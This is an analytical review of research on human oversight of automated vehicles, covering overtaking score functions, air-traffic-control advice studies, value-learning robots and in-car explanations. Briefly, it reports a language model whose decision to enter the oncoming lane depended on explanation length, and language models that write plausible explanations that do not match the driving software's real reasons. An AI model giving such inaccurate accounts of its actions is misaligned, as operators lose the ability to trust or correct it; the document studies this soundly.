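- cyclist = e^(−0.2(8 − *d*)) × e^(−0.2(*s* − 5)), where *d* is the distance to the car in metres, if less than 8, and *s* is the number of seconds it has spent that close, once this exceeds 5
- policymaker = e^(−0.2*x*), where *x* is how many metres the car is over the centre line

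The cyclist's first term here follows the companion paper. The framework paper gives the term the opposite sign, which would raise the cyclist's score above 1 as the car approached.

If any score falls below 0.7, the software requests a new path from the car's planner. The planner normally penalizes the oncoming lane almost like an obstacle, but after this request it can lower the penalty and search there too. In the simulation, the car followed the cyclist for about 11 seconds, slowing down and speeding up. At 11.5 seconds, the software detected that the driver's score was below 0.7, and the planner produced a path around the cyclist. The car reached its destination in 18 seconds, compared with 35 seconds without the check. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the overtaking, and all three scores returned to 1 afterwards.

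### What the scores reward

All the formulas use the same constant, so each term falls below 0.7 when the car is about 1.8 seconds or 1.8 metres past the limit.

| Concern | Limit | Score falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's time | 10 seconds within 12 metres | After 11.8 seconds |
| Cyclist's safety | 8 metres | Closer than 6.2 metres |
| Cyclist's comfort | 5 seconds within 8 metres | After 6.8 seconds |
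| Lane-keeping | The centre line | More than 1.8 metres over |

At 11.5 seconds the driver's formula still gives 0.74, so the software replanned slightly earlier than the published formula allows. That discrepancy is minor, but there is a bigger problem. Overtaking raises the driver's score but can push the others below the threshold. The lane-keeping score falls below 0.7 once the car is 1.8 metres over the line. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the cyclist is at its outer edge, a car within that limit is at most 5.3 metres from the cyclist, and the cyclist's score is below 0.7 at any distance under 6.2 metres. The car therefore cannot overtake on such a road and keep both scores above the threshold. Taken literally, the rule would make the car replan again while it was in the oncoming lane beside the cyclist.

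According to the formulas, the car can satisfy all three people indefinitely by staying 13 metres behind the cyclist. It is then in its own lane and outside both the cyclist's 8 metres and the driver's 12 metres, so every score is 1 however long the journey takes. The driver's score measures time spent close behind the cyclist rather than delay. A car that maximised these scores would make the driver as late as the car that never overtook, and the scores wouldn't show that she minded.

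The threshold also determines how long the car waits before making a new plan. At 0.9, the driver's score would trigger a new plan after 10.5 seconds, and at 0.5 after 13.5 seconds. Suryana and colleagues took the limits on time and distance from studies of cyclists and drivers, but they suggest that future work also base the threshold on data from people. A driver who would happily wait a minute behind a cyclist would find the overtaking at 11.5 seconds unexpected, even though the software did it on her behalf.

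### Weighing driver, cyclist and policymaker

The supervision framework detects that someone's score is too low but doesn't choose between alternative plans. That is the purpose of a companion paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. It averages each person's score over the whole trip and combines the averages:

plan score = balance × (*w*₁ × policymaker + *w*₂ × driver + *w*₃ × cyclist)

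The weights *w* add up to 1 and represent how much each person's reasons count. The balance function is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is zero:

balance = (1 − *r* / *L*) × *m*

Here *r* is the root mean square difference between the actual weights and equal weights, *L* is the length of the vector of equal weights, and *m* is the smallest weight divided by its equal share. Suppose the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each. Then *r* is 0.189, *L* is 0.577 and *m* is 0.6, so the balance is (1 − 0.327) × 0.6, or 0.40. The paper reports 0.487, which is the result without dividing by *L*.

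The error does not change which plan wins. The balance depends only on the weights, so with the same weights it multiplies every plan's score by the same number. Suppose, with invented averages, that overtaking scores 0.95 for the policymaker, 0.95 for the driver and 0.85 for the cyclist, and that following scores 1, 0.4 and 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the totals are 0.93 and 0.56 before balancing and 0.38 and 0.23 after it, so overtaking wins either way. The function changes the outcome only when someone's weight is exactly zero, because every plan then scores zero. A designer who gave the cyclist a weight of 0.001 would get very low scores but could still rank the plans almost as if the cyclist were not there.

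Suryana and colleagues compared four plans for a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the large gap, and giving more to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which plan scored highest.

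The formulas may explain why the smallest gap did so well. Suppose the car's centre is on the line, 2.5 metres from the cyclist. The cyclist's safety score is 0.33 and the policymaker's lane-keeping score is 1. If the car moves a metre further out, the cyclist's score rises to 0.41, but the lane-keeping score drops to 0.82. The drop is larger than the rise, so passing close scores better under equal weights. An exponential curve is steepest near its limit, so the first metre over the line counts for more than a metre of extra room for a cyclist who is already far too close to the car.

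The lane-keeping score is also lenient. A car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane, 1.75 metres over the line, scores 0.705, just enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might treat any crossing as illegal.

Averaging over the trip further reduces the effect of a close pass on the score. The cyclist's safety score is 0.20 even at zero distance. If the car came that close for one second of a 20-second trip and scored 1 for the rest, the cyclist's average would be 0.96. The researchers leave collision avoidance to the car's planner and controller, so their software would not approve a crash based on this average, but a high plan score is still no evidence that the plan is safe.

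Both Delft papers report simulations without human participants or oncoming traffic. Nobody asked drivers, cyclists or policymakers whether the scores matched their own view of the overtaking. The lack of oncoming traffic matters just as much, because an oncoming car is the main reason not to cross the line, and none of the three formulas accounts for one.

### Later tests with language models and with drivers

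*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), a later Delft study, added an oncoming car to the cyclist scenario and tested three versions of GPT-4.1, a model that takes both images and text, instead of people. Without further guidance, all three stayed behind the cyclist in every run. The researchers then gave the models 13 kinds of reason that experts on automated vehicles had raised in interviews, such as safety, fairness and efficiency. With these, the full-size model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when also told to reason in steps. Most of the experts had also favoured overtaking, despite the solid lines.

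The model's choices were much less stable when an oncoming car was 8.5 seconds away. With one set of instructions, it overtook in 93% of runs when its explanation could be any length, but in none when the explanation was limited to a few sentences. An operator could hardly learn to predict a vehicle whose decision to enter the oncoming lane depended on the length of its explanation. Varying the time spent behind the cyclist between 12 and 24 seconds had no measurable effect, although this time triggers overtaking in the supervision framework. Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry made it less likely to overtake.

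*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment with 24 people aged 23 to 36. The experiment didn't test the score functions, and the researchers recruited participants in 2023 and 2024, before either framework appeared. Participants repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road while automation helped them steer. In every automated drive, the system failed without warning and headed for a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene. Afterwards, participants rated, among other things, how far they felt the car had understood their intentions.

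Drivers felt less understood when they and the automation had pushed the steering wheel in opposite directions. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between driving data and ratings and confirmed only this one, but its *p*-value of 0.001 makes it unlikely to be a chance result of testing 15 links. A car might therefore be able to use steering conflict as a continuous signal that its plan differs from the driver's, without a questionnaire or a model of the driver's expectations.

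The signal has a serious limitation, because the automation in this experiment followed a recorded path and never adapted to the drivers. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make people feel understood. A carmaker could therefore reduce conflict by making the wheel easier to overrule, and drivers might rate the car higher even though it still planned to steer into the motorcyclist.

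## Deciding whether the vehicle should choose as the operator would

After Tuesday, the commuter expects her car to accelerate into the bend, although she would slow down if she were driving. Conformance is how closely the automation's choice matches the one this operator would have made, so it is low here even though the car does what she expects. Designers can increase conformance by recording how she drives and having the car copy her, hoping that she will trust the car more and interrupt it less. The most careful experiments on whether this works were done in air traffic control.

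### What air traffic control can and cannot tell us about driving

When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, which air traffic controllers call a conflict, controllers can usually resolve it in several ways. They can turn either aircraft left or right, send it in front of the other or behind it, or change its speed. Aircraft lose separation if they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. Because this limit is the same for everybody, researchers can compare solutions that differ in style but are all safe. Style and safety are harder to separate on the road, where a driver who likes to follow closely also has less room to stop.

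Controllers also resolve a conflict with one or two commands, which researchers can record and replay. According to an article in Leonardo Times, earlier attempts to build automation that reasons like a controller treated all controllers as alike, so they could not guarantee a match with any one person. Westin, Borst and Hilburn warned in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (2013) that poor acceptance can lead to disuse.

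These experiments differ from driving mainly in that the automation gives advice and waits for an answer. The nearest equivalent is a remote assistant who approves or rejects a driverless taxi's proposal. A supervising driver rarely gets a proposal, because her car acts and she either leaves it in charge or takes over. Controllers are also trained professionals who usually have minutes to resolve a conflict, while a driver may have a second or two.

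### Controllers who received their own solutions

Researchers on the MUFASA project tested whether people would accept advice from a machine that solved problems exactly as they did. Nobody could build such a machine, so the researchers faked one. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how sixteen air traffic controllers at Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. The researchers presented each conflict four times, rotating the map and renaming the entry and exit points to disguise the repeats.

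About two weeks later, the controllers returned and worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice repeated each controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half came from colleagues who had resolved the same conflicts differently but safely. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and they said afterwards that they had not recognised any of it as their own.

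They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. Advice was therefore more acceptable when it matched their own solution, even though the alternative was equally workable.

Busy traffic raised acceptance almost as much as matching did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin first suggests that they may not have evaluated the advice fully under time pressure, but later argues that they did evaluate it, and that quiet traffic gave them time to try alternatives. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because all the advice was safe and the controllers had been told that it would always resolve the conflict, so they risked nothing by accepting it without checking. Without any unsafe advice, the study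 also could not test whether people are more likely to accept bad advice when it resembles their own decisions.

### Why people reject their own decisions

The controllers also rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. The count is 61 of 256 in *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page for a follow-up project, and 64 in Westin's thesis. The follow-up tested three explanations: that controllers are inconsistent over time, that they are biased against advice from a machine or from anyone else, and that the display did not help them understand the advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* reports the results from 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

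To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance rates could show almost no difference between the two labels. Two people admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although only the label differed. How closely advice seems to match a person's own solution may therefore depend partly on where they think it came from.

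The nine trainees tested the display, and half of their scenarios used a version that showed more of the safe headings and speeds at once. They found this version easier to understand but accepted no more advice with it. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The solutions may also have matched each trainee's own style less closely than in the first study, because the researchers averaged the trainee's earlier solutions instead of replaying one of them.

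Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation. All 14 controllers had resolved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, and most were consistent in their broad strategy but not in the details. Eleven made the same choice every time about whether to send the aircraft they were steering behind or in front of the other one. But according to Westin's fuller analysis, only one chose the same aircraft, type of manoeuvre and direction all four times. An adviser that copied a controller's broad strategy could therefore match most of them, but one that copied exact commands would often differ from the controller's own choice.

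Inconsistency could explain all the Irish controllers' rejections if only about 42% of the replays matched what they would do now. This rough estimate assumes that they accepted every matching replay and accepted the rest at the same rate as their colleagues' solutions, 56.6%, for an overall rate of 75%. A 42% match is low for a person's agreement with herself, but plausible for exact commands.

Controllers were also poor at describing what they did. When the researchers showed the 14 Swedish controllers a picture of the right-angle conflict and asked how they would resolve it, four said they would turn one particular aircraft behind the other. Nobody suggested turning the other aircraft behind that one, although this had been the most common single-aircraft solution in the simulator. A designer who asks drivers how they would take a bend may likewise get answers that don't match their driving.

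### Personal, group and optimised advice

The MAHALO project replaced the disguised replays with software. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe its main experiment, published in 2022. Of the 34 controllers who took part, the researchers analysed 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice:

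- Personal advice followed the individual controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised advice came from software that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, without using any controller's solutions.

Each kind of advice had three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only the advised heading, the next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also gave the reason in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios and could adjust the advice before carrying it out.

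No kind of advice did best throughout.

| | Agreement with the advice | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | Higher for optimised than for personal or group | Controllers altered the planned separation least with optimised advice |
| Italy, scenario B | No overall difference between kinds of advice | Workload tended to rise as advice became less personal |
| Sweden, scenario A | Higher for personal and optimised than for group | Controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice |
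| Sweden, scenario B | Higher for personal and group than for optimised | Controllers altered the planned separation most with optimised advice |

The level of explanation had no significant effect overall. In the second Italian scenario, more explanation raised agreement with group advice but lowered agreement with the other two kinds. Westin and colleagues suggest that when controllers can see what separation the software is aiming for, they can more easily tell that they would have chosen a different one.

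The researchers conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Swedish results support this better than the Italian ones, but neither set tests it well because the personal advice often didn't closely match the controller's own solutions. Six solutions to each conflict were too few to train a reliable network for one person, so the researchers built the personal models by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers, however, varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In Italian scenario A, when given the least explanation, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was. MUFASA remains the better test of a close match because it used decisions that its controllers had actually made.

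The optimised advice also differed between the two countries, because the researchers had given the software different options. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for about 10.5. Italian controllers may have liked it better because of the timing or the separation, whatever they thought of personal advice.

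Preferred separation explains some of the disagreement. Westin and colleagues split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual margin was to the one in the optimised advice. In Swedish scenario B, with the fullest explanation, the closer half typically changed the separation by 1.05 nautical miles and the other half by 3.24. Eleven comparisons between the halves were statistically significant, ten of them in favour of the closer half. If the researchers compared the halves on all seven measures, at every level of explanation and in all four scenarios, they made 84 comparisons and would expect about four significant results by chance. The pattern is therefore probably real, but any one of the results could be due to chance.

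This suggests a simpler kind of matching, in which the driver chooses one setting and the car doesn't need a model of how she drives. Westin and colleagues propose that controllers adjust the separation margin themselves while the software optimises everything else. A carmaker could likewise let drivers set the gap to the vehicle ahead, provided that the shortest setting is still safe.

MAHALO's researchers also found drawbacks to personalised advice. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's official summary, warns that it may push operators towards one way of solving a problem. For example, the software always turned a single aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Advice can also add work, because controllers have to compare it with their own solution. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control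 systems*, the controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to accept its solutions without inspecting them.

That reluctance is useful because a familiar solution can still be wrong. Conformance only means that the system does what the individual controller would do. The project's own vocabulary obscures this. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts AI systems by conformance and transparency, and describes those with high conformance as "doing the right thing" and those with low conformance as "doing a strange thing".

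### Learning what a person values

Software can try to learn the values behind a person's actions instead of copying the actions. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 54 students in two experiments. Each participant guided a simulated soldier through 40 buildings that might contain gunmen. A drone scanned each building and reported the chance of a threat. Software then recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or going straight in. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, while going straight in meant the soldier lost 5 points of health if a gunman was there.

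The right choice depends on how much the person cares about health compared with time. The researchers express this as a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

reward = −*w* × health lost − (1 − *w*) × time lost

In ordinary reinforcement learning, software receives a reward formula and learns which actions earn the most. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's actions to infer the reward she seems to be pursuing. Bhat and colleagues' software starts with a prior, an initial estimate of how likely each value of *w* is. After each building, it raises the probability of the values that would have made the person's choice likely and lowers the probability of the others.

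A person may also follow a recommendation because she trusts the software, whatever her own values. The researchers allow for this by assuming that

chance of following = trust + (1 − trust) × *q*

where *q* is the chance that she would have chosen the recommended action unaided. The software estimates trust with a version of the Beta model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software starts with equal odds that a participant is cautious or hasty. On her own, a cautious person would send the robot into this building 90% of the time and a hasty one 20% of the time. Her trust is 0.6, meaning that she follows the recommendation 60% of the time and otherwise chooses for herself. If the software recommends going straight in and she sends the robot anyway, the probability of that choice is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for a cautious person and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for a hasty one. The probability that she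 is cautious therefore rises from 50% to 82%. If the software had recommended the robot and she had sent it, those probabilities would have been 0.96 and 0.68, and the probability that she is cautious would have risen only to 59%. The software therefore learns most when people overrule it, and learns slowly from an operator who trusts it and follows its advice.

Every participant completed three missions, each with a different version of the software. One version used fixed weights and assumed that the person shared them. Another learned the person's weights to predict her trust and choices, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive version learned the person's weights and used them as its own.

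In the first experiment, with 30 people, the software started with a good prior, which the researchers had calculated from data on earlier participants at the same university. In the second, with 24 people, it started with every weight equally likely.

| | Good prior, fixed weights | Good prior, adaptive | No good prior, fixed weights | No good prior, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
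| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Performance score | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Without a good prior, adapting substantially raised trust and agreement and lowered workload. The version that learned people's weights but did not act on them did barely better than the fixed one, with an average trust of 0.45. With a good prior, adapting did not raise trust, and people intended to rely on the adaptive version less than on the fixed one. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the software seem less predictable, but they did not test this.

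The differences in performance were not statistically significant in either experiment, but with so few participants, a modest gain or loss could have gone undetected. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) discuss the second experiment again in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. By their explanation, participants made similar choices whatever the software recommended, and agreement rose because the adaptive software's recommendations had moved closer to those choices.

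A good default may produce more trust than adaptation. Trust was 0.73 with fixed weights in the first experiment and 0.65 with adaptive weights in the second, though the comparison is rough because different people took part. All the participants were students at one university, and a carmaker with customers of all ages in many countries would find it harder to choose one default that suits everyone.

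Bhat and colleagues also ran simulations to see when a mismatch in values matters. A cautious simulated person's trust in risk-taking software fell sharply, but mainly when threats were common, and it stayed fairly high when they were rare. Trust was generally low when the person and the software were both extremely cautious, even though their values matched, because the software kept sending the robot into buildings that turned out to be empty and the person judged it by the result. The simulated people followed the researchers' own formulas for trust and choice, so the results follow from those formulas and still need testing on real people.

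### Whose values define success

Trust in the second experiment rose by half, although the drone was no better at detecting gunmen. The recommendations suited people better, but two features of the study mean it cannot show whether they were safer.

The software's trust model counts a recommendation as a success if it gives the person at least as much reward as the alternative, according to her own weights. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 units before weighting. A hasty person might give health a weight of 0.2 and time a weight of 0.8. If the software advises her to go straight in and a waiting gunman hurts the soldier, the weighted penalty is 0.2 × 10, or 2. Sending the robot would have caused a delay, with a weighted penalty of 0.8 × 10, or 8. The model therefore records a success and raises its estimate of her trust.

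The performance score weights the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time by the priorities the participant stated before the mission. If a mission ends with 30% of health and 60% of the time left, it scores 54 if the participant gave health a weight of 0.2, and 36 if she gave it 0.8. Software could therefore score well by helping a reckless participant take risks. Most people in this task cared more about health than time, so adapting to them probably made the recommendations more cautious. A separate count of injuries under each version would have shown whether it did.

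If a car learns to take bends fast because its driver likes to, and counts each fast bend as a success, its record will improve even as its margin for error shrinks.

### When matching is worth its cost

Matching the operator's choice most clearly helps when several plans are safe and the operator has to approve one. A remote assistant who would wait behind a delivery lorry may reject a taxi's proposal to go round it, even if both plans are safe, and the taxi then blocks the street until they agree on a plan. Matching is also more useful when people's preferences differ widely, because a shared default suits fewer of them.

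Matching the operator's choices is less useful when operators hand over to one another. Westin and colleagues (2015) point out that a controller who takes over a sector must understand what the previous one was doing and why. The same applies to remote assistants who change shifts, or to a couple who share a car. A vehicle that has learned one person's habits may surprise the next person who uses it.

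The 2015 study also proposes that a new system match the operator closely at first, then move gradually towards better solutions as the operator comes to trust it. These experiments did not test this approach, and it carries a risk of overtrust. Westin warns in his thesis that matching can raise trust regardless of how well a system performs. An operator who came to trust the system because it chose as she would have chosen would have no evidence about the different solutions it offered later.

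The largest potential drawback of copying the operator is the loss of a second opinion. Suppose a remote assistant reviews 1,000 proposals from a driverless taxi, 10 of them unsafe. He approves safe proposals at the rates from the MUFASA study, 57% when the taxi plans independently and 75% when it copies him, so copying prevents about 180 needless rejections. Suppose also that he would spot 8 of the 10 unsafe proposals from an independent planner, but only a quarter of those from a planner that copies him, because they repeat his own mistakes and look right to him. He would then approve 7 or 8 unsafe proposals when the taxi copies him, compared with 2 when it plans independently.

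All of these figures except the two approval rates are invented, but they suggest adding a separate safety check before having the assistant copy the operator's choices. If the check removes nine in ten of the unsafe proposals before the assistant sees them, copying lets through only about one more unsafe proposal in every 2,000, and the operator still avoids nearly all the needless rejections.

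## Telling the operator what the vehicle is about to do

A plan can pass a safety check even if the operator would never have chosen it. Suppose the commuter's car is about to brake because a vehicle two places ahead is braking, but the road looks clear to her. The plan is sound, but she may override it unless she gets a message about what is coming. If the plan were based on a perception error, the same message might lead her to allow an unsafe manoeuvre. Designers have to decide what to show, when, in how much detail and to whom, and find out whether the messages bring trust closer to the vehicle's reliability or only raise it.

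### Actions, reasons and uncertainty

A spoken message can name the car's action ("Car is braking") or the reason for it ("Obstacle ahead"). Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested both kinds of message on 64 students in a simulator. The students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, one group heard the action, another heard the reason, a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing.

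Drivers who heard only the action ("Car is braking") drove worst, running over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason drove best, at 1.06 times, but felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Hearing the reason made drivers rate the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable.

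The driving result is fragile. Of the six driving measures, only running over the road edge differed significantly, and its *p*-value of about 0.01 would narrowly miss significance after a correction for six tests. The students were also steering throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether messages help a supervising driver decide when to take over.

A display can also draw the vehicle's planned path. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports an experiment where showing this path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users added to drivers' mental load. A drawn path would not have helped the commuter on Tuesday unless it also showed speed, because her car was going to follow the bend correctly but too fast.

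The 2026 paper also contrasts two ways of showing uncertainty, which is how unsure the vehicle is about what it has detected or whether it can cope. A simple human-like symbol made drivers more aware of the situation and more trusting, while Helldin and colleagues' abstract bars made them less trusting and quicker to take over. Whether a change in trust is good depends on how well the car is coping. Lower trust is an improvement if the car is struggling, and in Kunze and colleagues' experiment trust fell when visibility was poor. If the vehicle's confidence score is inaccurate, the uncertainty display will be too.

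### Before the action or after it

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Everyone took four drives of six to eight minutes, and in each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as stopping for a police vehicle. In one drive it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, in another within a second afterward, and in a third not at all. In the remaining drive it explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission.

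Participants trusted the car significantly more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it gave no explanation (*p* = 0.013), explained them late (*p* = 0.018) or asked for permission (*p* = 0.04). Explanation alone made no difference, since the drives with early and late explanations, averaged together, scored no higher than the drive without one. Participants also thought the car less intelligent when it asked for permission. Du and colleagues review earlier work that fits this pattern. Forster and colleagues found more trust when a car announced its actions in advance, while Körber and colleagues found that explaining a takeover request afterwards improved drivers' sense of understanding but not their trust.

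Differences between the events may explain part of Du and colleagues' result. According to their list, the drive with late explanations included a truck that had stopped abruptly, while the drive with early ones included an oversized vehicle, a detour around traffic and an approaching police car. If each timing had its own events, some may have been more alarming than others. The car also acted reasonably every time, and the researchers told participants not to take over. The experiment could therefore show that early explanations raise trust, but not that they calibrate it.

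A car also often cannot give seven seconds' notice. At 120 km/h it covers about 230 metres in that time, so a car that first detects a stopped lorry at 200 metres cannot explain its braking seven seconds ahead. For sudden hazards, the driver has to know beforehand what the car can and cannot do.

### Before the drive

Kraus and colleagues tested this kind of advance information in the second of two simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people rode along a motorway in an automated car and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway and stopped at the roadside. This group's average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre.

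The first takeover request had a similar effect. Across both groups, trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 and then recovered fully. After a second request near the end, trust fell from 5.86 to 5.47, then to 5.27 at the last rating, so repeated requests may reduce trust for longer.

The second experiment had 47 participants. Before driving, some learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and trigger a safe stop. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would stop safely if it malfunctioned.

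| Trust, from 1 to 7 | Before the malfunction | Just after it | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little information (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Full information and practice (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Telling people about the system's weaknesses did not significantly lower their trust at the start, and it seems to have prevented most of the later dip. However, the groups were small, and Kraus and colleagues tested for a dip in each group separately instead of comparing the two dips. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the information from that of the practice stop.

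Trust can be steady without being calibrated. In the first experiment, drivers whose car had malfunctioned reported average trust of 5.99 after the seven manoeuvres, compared with 5.72 for drivers whose car had worked perfectly. The difference was not significant, and by then the ratings no longer reflected the malfunction. That could be reasonable, since the car had stopped safely. A better test of the advance information would be whether informed drivers trust the car less when a white truck appears ahead but just as much on an empty road.

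### How much detail, and for whom

A driver has little time to read or listen, and extra detail can distract her from the road. Even people with more time, such as the air traffic controllers in MAHALO, don't reliably agree more when given more explanation. But a remote assistant looking at a stationary taxi may need to see the alternatives it rejected before approving its route.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the people who need explanations into three groups: end users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. In one example, an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly while she is crossing a road alone. There are no witnesses, so investigators would need a record of what the vehicle observed and which rules and signs it acted on. Developers would also want technical detail about the software. Neither kind of information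 would help a driver who has two seconds to decide whether to brake.

End users also differ in what they can do with an explanation. If a car announces that it is moving because the light is green, a passenger in a driverless taxi can only feel reassured or worried, but a supervising driver can look at the light and take over if it is red. The message to a supervising driver should therefore name something she can check and reach her before the car moves.

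### Explanations written by language models

Researchers wrote the messages in these older experiments in advance, so they could cover only events they expected. A language model can compose an explanation for almost any scene. *What's Happening* (2025) describes a system that does this and combines the text with other ways of presenting information. The system raised passengers' average trust by over 8% in ordinary driving, low visibility and emergency braking.

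This supports the older finding that explanations can increase trust, but higher trust in low visibility may not be better. If fog makes a car less reliable, a well-calibrated passenger should trust it less in fog. Raising trust improves calibration only if the passenger trusted the car too little to begin with, which an average trust score cannot show.

The explanations can also be wrong. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a trial in which a model described four driving scenes and answered follow-up questions, such as why the car had done one thing rather than another. It answered correctly for three scenes, but for the fourth it gave a wrong explanation and then could not justify it. With only four scenes, this result is consistent with a long-run accuracy anywhere from 19% to 99%, and newer models may do much better.

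The main difficulty, which better models would not remove, is that an explanation can fit the scene without giving the driving software's actual reason for acting. The follow-up questions checked the answers only against the scene. A model shown a pedestrian and a braking car will naturally write that the car is braking for the pedestrian, even if it is braking for a shadow. The operator would then trust the car to stop for the next pedestrian, although it may not have detected this one.

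### Wrong explanations for correct driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short videos of simulated automated driving. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation gave that reason, the second attributed the braking to a cyclist, and the third described the car as merging right because of a cyclist. The researchers analysed only scenes in which the car drove correctly.

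| | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Comfort in relying on it (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Wrong explanations made people think the car drove worse, although its driving had not changed. Confidence was another 0.45 points lower when the announced action would have caused a crash. The experiment had no version without explanations, so it doesn't show whether accurate explanations are better than none. Participants also saw all three versions of a scene, which probably made the errors easier to notice than on a real journey.

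Trust fell in this study and, judged by the driving in the videos, moved away from the car's actual reliability. But the participants may have been reasoning well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a passenger thinks there is a 10% chance that her car is misreading the road. If the car gives a wrong explanation half the time when it misreads the road and 5% of the time otherwise, one wrong explanation should raise her estimate to 53%. If a separate language model writes the explanations and its errors are independent of the car's, her estimate should stay at 10%. The same loss of trust would therefore be well calibrated in the first car but not in the second. Passengers can't tell which car they are in unless the manufacturer tells them where the explanations come from.

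Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, varied how much of the car's perception its explanations revealed. In virtual reality, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes, one in each of three cars. One car gave vague explanations that called every moving object other than a pedestrian a "vehicle". The other two gave specific explanations, which exposed any mistakes, such as taking a pedestrian for a cyclist. One was wrong in 1 of 22 explanations and the other in 12 of 24. All three cars drove correctly.

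| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made passengers feel less safe, but the ratings (4.89 and 4.93) did not differ significantly.

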